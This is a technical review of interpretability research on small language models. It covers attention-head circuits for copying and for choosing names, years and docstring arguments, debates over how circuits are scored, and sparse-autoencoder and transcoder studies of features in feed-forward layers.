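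If the earlier continuations differ, the head divides its attention among them. Suppose a story has characters named Zelko and Zelda, which the tokenizer splits into "Zel" and "ko", and "Zel" and "da". If each name has occurred once, a head that matches only one token gives equal weight to "ko" and "da" at the next "Zel". The head could do better by matching more of the preceding text, for example if "brave" came before both the earlier "Zelko" and the new "Zel". Otherwise, the model needs another mechanism to track which character the sentence is about.

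Tokenisation can also make induction heads fail. When "Ralph" splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, a strict induction head has no earlier "R" to match, even if "Ralph" has appeared many times as a single token. A one-layer model's cruder skip-trigram still works here because it stores the link between "Ralph" and "alph" in its weights. The induction heads Redwood studied also copied some tokens with similar meanings, so real heads are somewhat more flexible than strict matching.

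### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Some heads make copying less likely. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads that attended to the same places as induction heads but lowered the logit of the token there. The researchers did not explain these heads.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains a related head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the logit of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war". Its QK circuit compares the model's current prediction in the residual stream with the earlier tokens. Its OV circuit has the opposite sign to a copying head's, so attending to a token makes that token less likely.

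To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, they removed everything else the head does and ran the model on ordinary web text. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence from the full model's predictions. This is unusually strong evidence for the role of a single head, because it covers general text and not just prompts chosen to show the behaviour.

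Copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average by correcting overconfident copying heads. But when the repeated word is the right answer, direct logit attribution makes the suppression head look harmful, as in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Copy suppression also distorts ablation experiments. If a researcher removes a head that copies a name, the suppression head responds by lowering that name's logit less, so the copying head seems less important than it was. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this effect accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for removed heads in one narrow task.

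## Circuits for particular choices of word

Induction and copy suppression are single operations that can act on almost any text. In 2022 and 2023, researchers also traced the sequence of steps a small model uses to make one particular kind of word choice. They filled a fixed template with random words, so that each prompt had a known answer, and looked for the circuit that produces that answer. Three of these circuits, which choose a name, a year and the next argument in a piece of code, became standard examples.

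### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model's accuracy on this task was 79.7%, probably because any top word other than the correct name counted as an error.

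A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do something similar. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, taking replacement values from prompts that contain three different names and so have no correct answer.

| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
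|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Record where the repeated name first occurred |
| Previous-token heads | token after the first "John" | first "John" | Let the induction heads find this token |
| Induction heads | second "John" | token after the first "John" | Make the same record by another route |
| Four inhibition heads | "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
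| Three name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Two negative name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Eight backup name movers | "to" | varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name through one of these heads, that name was among the head's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

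Induction heads normally copy a token, but in this circuit they mainly pass on a location. When Wang and colleagues replaced the record with one from a prompt whose names were in different places, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they replaced the inhibition heads' own output. Replacing it with a record of different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect.

Surprisingly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. McDougall and colleagues later explained the behavior of one negative name mover, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from 0), as copy suppression.

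Indirect object identification can be done with a smaller circuit than GPT-2 small's. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models only on a symbolic version of the task, and a model with two layers of one head each did about as well as one with more heads. The redundancy in GPT-2 small's circuit probably comes from learning the task as one small part of predicting web text.

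### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. They then applied three tests, using the average logit difference F for the model M and the circuit C:

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M).
- Completeness: the two should stay close after losing the same parts. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small.
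- Minimality: every part should matter. For each one, there should be some set of other parts whose removal makes its own removal noticeable.

Completeness matters because models have backup routes. Suppose a model has two separate routes to "Mary", either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only the first route is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both the model and the circuit, the model still answers correctly through the second route, while the circuit can't.

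The 26 heads had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's. Each head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worst on completeness. The gaps between the circuit and the model were small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, but it failed even the easier completeness tests.

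The 87% also depends on the feed-forward layers, which nobody explained. Wang and colleagues left them all in place, and the model can't do the task when all but the first are removed.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

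### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They varied the noun, century and starting year, and left out years that the tokenizer keeps as one token.

The metric was the total probability of all later years minus that of all other years, because a logit difference between two tokens would have been too narrow for a task with many acceptable answers. The model scored 81.7%, where 100% would mean that all its probability went to later years.

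The path patching experiments changed the starting year to end in "01". A component that normally raises the scores of years after 32 then raises those of years after 01, which produces errors that are easy to detect. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, and the feed-forward layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the last position. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above 32, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years, a plausible length for a war or a dynasty. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through the layers after it.

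This comparison requires more than one neuron. A neuron adds the same vector every time, scaled up or down, so it might favour years above 50 more or less strongly but can't move the boundary from 50 to 32. Many neurons with different boundaries can move it together. In layer 10, the ten most important neurons already gave a rough version of the right pattern.

When the circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received "01", the score was 72.7%, or 89% of the original. Reversing the inputs lowered the score to −36.6%, which means the model favoured years that were too early. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient and necessary for these prompts.

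Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on prompts outside the original template. It kept 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on prompts about a range of prices. On a list of increasing years it kept only 67.8%, but adding one feed-forward layer and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%.

The model also used the circuit on prompts where it led to the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model used the same parts and again predicted a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model used other parts and repeated "32". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and a general understanding of numbers. It may be a lookup table of later years that certain contexts activate.

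### Choosing the next argument in a docstring

The third circuit comes from one of Nanda's toy language models, with four layers of attention and no feed-forward layers. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) looked for code that this model predicted much better than a three-layer one, as Nanda had suggested. They chose docstrings, the comments that describe a Python function's arguments in order. In simplified form:

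```
def name(self, load, size, files, last):
    """text
    :param load: text
    :param size: text
    :param
```

The next token should be "files", and the model predicted such tokens correctly about 75% of the time. The circuit has three main steps:

1. At the last "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to "size", which followed the previous "param", and copies it.
2. In the function's first line, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to "files". The position of "files" now has a record of the argument before it.
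3. At the last "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend most to the argument whose record matches "size", and copy "files".

This is an induction circuit in which the match spans a comma and two separate lists. Head 1.4 has different functions at different positions in the same prompt, so the single label "induction head" would describe it poorly. It also has to favor "size" over "load", since both followed a "param". Head 0.4, whose attention to the start of the text weakens with distance, provides the information about which word came later. Swapping head 0.4's attention at the two words reversed which one head 1.4 favored.

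Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model also uses the simpler method of giving the third argument on the third line. They added arguments to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. On these prompts the full model was right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

A circuit of eight heads, including some that only help the main steps, was right 42% of the time. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly better than the full model. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. Some parts of the model evidently interfere with this task, so a circuit can score well by leaving them out.

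### How the choice of ablation changes the score

All these scores depend on what replaces the parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. Suppose a circuit for the Mary and John prompt leaves out one earlier head, whose output is a number x. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3x, and on this prompt x is 1.2. A component of 1.0 is the same for every prompt from the template and indicates that a name comes next. The remaining 0.2 favours "Mary" and would be −0.2 if the answer were "John".

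| Replacement for the missing head | x | Logit difference | Share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 1.2 | 3.6 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average over three-name prompts | 1.0 | 3.0 | 83% |
| Value from a prompt whose answer is "John" | 0.8 | 2.4 | 67% |

Every row tests the same circuit with different replacement values. Zeros remove even the signal that a name is due, so the circuit must work without it. An average preserves that signal, so the circuit only has to determine which name. A value from the other prompt introduces some evidence for "John", and the circuit must produce the correct name despite it.

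Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including the three above, and found no two the same. Besides choosing the replacement value, researchers decide whether to remove whole heads or single connections, and whether to do so at every position. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by removing heads. Miller and colleagues found that even choices that look minor can greatly change a circuit's score, though they don't conclude that circuits are meaningless. They argue that the ablation helps to define the task, so researchers should state exactly what they claim a circuit can do.

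Critics also object to averages, because the model may never produce the average activation, and averaging removes variation that the model may depend on. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges these objections but uses averages anyway, arguing that the loss is modest and that averages give much more complete circuits than activation patching does.

Many later studies subtract a baseline, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does:

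faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, but scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48. It did the task far more decisively than the full model, so it describes the model poorly.

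Even so, the methods find more than noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100 random sets.

### One template, several circuits

An average over many prompts can hide differences between them, so *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in the two-name task. The method needs no second prompt. It starts with the heads that directly affect the answer and identifies what makes each one attend to a particular token. To do this, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier parts of the model, along directions taken from the head's QK circuit, and removes the most important contributions until the head stops attending to that token. It then repeats the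 process for the earlier heads.

The prompts used 15 wordings and two orders of names. The answer is the first name in the Mary and John prompt and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more, and the circuits formed many smaller groups.

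Name mover 9.9 belongs to both of GPT-2's groups but receives different information in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. This can't work when the answer is the first name, so the head relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure.

This result is consistent with much of the original account, since many of the same heads do the copying and steering, but it changes the explanation of how they identify the right name. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals had one that reliably separated texts with a strong signal from random texts. The method also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

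### Is a circuit specific to its task?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (May 2026) examined whether the same model parts recur across a task's prompts (consistency) and whether those parts differ from the ones found for other tasks (specificity). They studied six tasks, including the two-name task, addition and science questions, in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part with an automatic method and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

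They did this once with heads and whole feed-forward layers as the parts, and once with single neurons. The specificity gap in the table is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit. The two figures in each cell come from two scoring methods.

| Parts | Median share of a prompt's parts in the task's circuit | Specificity gap, percentage points |
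|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the right one. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In the two-name task, however, removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

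The choice of scoring method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and layers with an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. One of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56.

Li and Subramani argue that a model may generalise well because it reuses the same operations for many tasks, in which case the overlap between circuits reflects how the model works rather than a fault in the circuits. They also cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 medium in which 78% of the important heads were shared between the two-name task and a question about the colours of objects.

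Their criticism also applies unevenly to the older circuits. Much of the overlap came from whole feed-forward layers, which made up 14 of the 17 parts that all six tasks shared in one model. Wang and colleagues' circuit avoids this problem by leaving out feed-forward layers, but doesn't explain what they do. Hanna and colleagues included four feed-forward layers in their circuit, but they also examined what those layers contribute to the model's prediction of each year.

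### Starting from data

Using a template assumes that the model handles all of the template's prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (May 2026) tested this assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset, addition and entity binding (identifying which object is in which box). In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a circuit found on either task alone had a faithfulness of 0.12 or less on the other. But a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Almost all of its connections were also in one or both of those circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

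They then made variants of individual tasks, for example with three people instead of two, passive sentences, or letters in place of names. For each pair of variants, they tested whether a circuit found on one was faithful on the other. Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs for the two-name task transferred in both directions. Failure in only one direction is weaker evidence of separate circuits than failure in both, because a circuit for three names may contain the one for two names plus extra components.

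Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They score how much each connection contributes on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per group. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a mixture of prompts from the two-name task and repeated sequences. The method produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task, although it had no task labels.

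Within a single task, the results were less clear. The method separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, its circuits did not consistently show more structure than circuits from random groups. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that someone must still interpret. The approach also depends on automatic scores, and Li and Subramani's comparison is a reason to be careful with them.

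### From a template to ordinary text

A head may serve other functions on text that doesn't fit the template. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model, on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line, also linked the pieces of split words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Another had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Its broader role seems to be finding earlier content that the model is about to repeat. Both original descriptions were accurate for the prompts they were based on, but incomplete.

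The same limit applies to the three small-model circuits. The experiments show that GPT-2 small contains heads that can find a repeated name and copy the other one, and that these heads largely determine its choice on prompts like Wang and colleagues'. They leave open whether the model chooses names this way throughout a story, where several characters may appear many times, and whether the heads have other uses. Just adding the sentence about Mary produced many more wrong answers, along with attention patterns that the original analysis didn't cover.

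Claims about how a model handles ordinary text need to be tested on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues did this for head 10.7, measuring how much of its effect on web text comes from copy suppression. The studies of names, years and docstrings give no comparable figure. If a story contains "John gave a drink to", the name circuit is a good hypothesis about how the model chooses the next word, and a researcher can test it by patching the same heads in that story.

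## Features in the feed-forward layers

The circuit for choosing a name doesn't explain GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers, and such layers are hard to explain even in much smaller models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand".

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to interpret a model by looking at what each neuron responds to. "Towards Monosemanticity" describes one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. A researcher can't tell from this neuron's activation which of the four is present.

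### Early signs of readable neurons

Eldan and Li found some neurons in small story models that seemed easier to interpret than two neurons from GPT-2 XL, a much larger model. They ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through a TinyStories model with a million parameters and listed the tokens on which a neuron was most active. Of the first two neurons in the next-to-last layer, one was most active on pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other on verbs such as "pushed". A neuron in an earlier layer was most active on adjectives. The neuron with the largest activation responded to the first mention of the main character, such as "Sue" in "there was a modest girl named Sue". The two GPT-2 XL neurons had no apparent role.

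Eldan and Li also examined the 16 heads of a one-layer model. Some attended to tokens at a fixed distance, while others attended to the main things and people in the story, such as "banana", "Tom" and "Lucy". In one head, the "the" before "park" attended to "banana", but the model wrote "park", so this head's attention pattern was a poor predictor of the next word.

They presented this as preliminary. It covers only a few neurons and only the tokens with the highest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations but have several when weaker activations are included.

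### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a model has to store three features, "Korean", "citation" and "dialogue", in a two-dimensional vector. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The model stores an active feature by adding that feature's direction to the vector, and reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction.

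| Active features | Stored vector | "Korean" reading | "Citation" reading | "Dialogue" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Citation | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference. When only one feature is active, a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it completely. When two are active, each reads as half its true value, and when all three are active they cancel out. The first dimension changes with every feature, so a researcher looking only at it would see a mixture of all three.

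This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only 0.03% of tokens. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the third would cause an error on 1% of tokens, over 30 times as often. But if each feature were active half the time, they would interfere on half of all tokens. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were often active, but stored more, with some interference, when they were rare.

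Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. They also trained real models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

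### Sparse autoencoders

If features are rare directions, it may be possible to recover them by looking for directions that rebuild every activation vector from just a few active items. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that this is a long-established problem called sparse dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that researchers tested on board-game models are simple networks for solving it approximately. Bricken and colleagues' version takes a vector x of neuron activations and computes:

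f = ReLU(W_e · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d · f + b

The encoder W_e turns x into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero. Each column of the decoder W_d is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity. Every decoder column is fixed at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the second term by making f smaller and the columns longer.

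The penalty removes weak activity and reduces the recorded strength of the rest. If a feature is present with strength a and overlaps with no other, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and a strength of 0.08 as 0.

Some dictionary learning methods are more powerful than an SAE, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the model itself can't access. An SAE has much the same structure as a feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

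### The one-layer study

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. They then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They focused on the dictionary with 4,096 features. On a test set of 100 million tokens, 168 of these features were never active and 292 were active on fewer than one in a million tokens.

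*Towards Monosemanticity* checks individual features that respond to text a program can recognise. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. The feature misses some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature is active there.

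Consistent with this description, the feature raises the logits of Arabic characters when it is active, and removing it makes them less likely. When the researchers held a feature at a high value while the model generated text, the text fitted their description of that feature. This is strong evidence because the SAE was trained only on activations, without information about the model's output.

The feature's direction has sizeable contributions from 27 neurons, and no single neuron matches it. Even the most correlated neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

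Another feature responds to DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. When the feature and the checking program disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, the program missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. A third feature responds to base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and two symbols. The feature's correlation with the program was only 0.38, probably because the program also accepted other codes, such as hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature.

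The researchers chose these features because they were easy to check. To see how typical they were, one researcher scored 162 features and neurons at different activation strengths, without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Claude, a much larger language model, also wrote a description of each feature or neuron and used the description to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. These predictions were 74% accurate for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

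In a comment published with the study, Nanda reported that the main results held for another one-layer model. About 92% of that model's features were spread over many neurons, and only 4% were well described by a single neuron. But more than half of the features were hardly ever active, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret.

### Features that split

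The features in a dictionary depend on its size. With 512 features there was one for base64, with 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The three base64 features turned out to be meaningful. One is most active on letters and another on digits. The digit feature predicts that the next token won't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two digits in a row into one token. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

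Splitting also produced over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. A small dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary has a separate feature for "the" in machine learning writing, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

This makes it hard to treat any one dictionary as the list of features the model uses. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has tight clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster while a larger one separates the features within it. If so, researchers are choosing a level of detail when they choose a dictionary's size.

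The penalty may also create some of these features. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Using two features adds 2λ to the loss, while a single feature for "the in physics", pointing between them, adds only √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore lower its loss with a combined feature even if the model has none. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the model probably does use some combined features. Two separate features can only add their effects on the logits, whereas a combined one can favour exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

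### Features linked by the generated text

Features in a one-layer model can affect one another through the text the model writes, even though there is no later feed-forward layer for them to influence. One feature is active on capitalised words in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE and makes an underscore more likely. Once the model has written the underscore, a second feature becomes active and makes another capitalised word more likely. The base64 feature similarly makes tokens that will activate it again more likely.

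In larger dictionaries, a chain of features seems to reproduce part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a stock legal phrase in many software licences. Such chains offer a rare explanation of how a small model produces several tokens in a row. They aren't circuits in the usual sense, because the model learned each prediction separately from real text.

### Subject and verb in Pythia-70M

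Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the parts of circuits in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of every layer. They looked for features that help the model match a verb to its subject, as in "The teacher is" and "The teachers are".

Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's effect from the slope of the output:

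effect ≈ slope × (activation in the second prompt − activation in the first)

Suppose a "singular noun" feature has an activation of 0.8 on "teacher" and 0.1 on "teachers", and each unit of activation lowers the log-probability of "are" relative to "is" by 2. The estimated effect of replacing the first activation with the second is −2 × (0.1 − 0.8), or 1.4 in favour of "are". The slope, here −2, can change between the two activations, so the researchers averaged it over ten points between them.

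Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a single error term can contain far more information than a neuron. The SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues added the missing part to their circuits as error terms. Without the error terms for the residual stream, performance fell sharply.

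One circuit, examined by hand, handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly favour matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause and help carry this information to the end of the clause. The model uses many of the same features for "The secretaries near the cars". This account is more detailed than a list of heads and layers, but the circuit had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lies outside it.

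Features can also be useful without a complete circuit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from texts in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then removed features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on texts in which gender did not predict profession.

### Transcoders and GPT-2 small

An SAE shows which features are present before or after a feed-forward layer, but not how the layer gets from one set to the other. Each feature usually involves many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaces the layer with a transcoder, a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method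 to models of cell data, uses this loss:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The only change from the SAE's loss is the target. The transcoder reads the layer's input x and has to predict its output, MLP(x). The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later one is then:

contribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the first feature's decoder direction and eⱼ is the second's encoder direction. If their dot product is 0.5 and the first feature has an activation of 2, it contributes 1.0 to the second feature's input. Only the activation depends on the text, so researchers can calculate the dot product from the transcoder's weights alone.

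Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features. They also used transcoders to study the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for choosing a later year.

Superposition complicates the fixed part of the formula. In the example with three features, "Korean" and "citation" have a dot product of −0.5 although they are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such accidental connections a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general, rather than on one text.

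### What the reconstruction misses

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer their features explain by replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. If removing the layer raised the loss by 0.50 nats, using these reconstructions instead would raise it by about 0.11 and 0.03 nats, respectively.

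Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, each with little effect on the average loss, so recovering the last few percent of the layer's contribution may take a very large number of them. Some of the features that count towards the 79% may also be hard to interpret, so the share of the layer's contribution that anyone has explained is at most 79% and could be much lower.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

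An SAE's good reconstruction and readable features might also come from the text itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each feature, and they measured how well the description identified the tokens on which the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights were nearly the same.

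A random model can produce readable features because it still gives each token a consistent vector. A feature active only on "file" is easy to describe but involves no learned computation. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained models covered more varied tokens in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

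The result is less damaging for small models. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in Pythia-70M. In a similar earlier check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-token features, but they could make little sense of the others. SAEs also scored much better on trained board-game models than on untrained ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

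### Known features and random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could recover known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features.

| | All features equally common: variance explained | Features recovered | Some features much rarer: variance explained | Features recovered |
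|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the SAE types | about 67% | almost none | 71% | 7–9% |
| TopK SAE | not comparable | 99.9% | 71% | 43% |

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features active on each input instead of using a penalty. Its near-perfect result in the first test shows that the information was there and the other three types missed it. In the second test, all four types mainly found the most common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features.

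It is less clear how far this applies to the one-layer study, because none of the four types was the simple SAE with a penalty that Bricken and colleagues used. Heap and colleagues found that this type recovered artificial features almost perfectly when the penalty was in the right range and the dictionary was large enough. Their data was probably easier, since Korznikov and colleagues, who used 32 times as many features as dimensions, note that earlier tests typically used only about twice as many.

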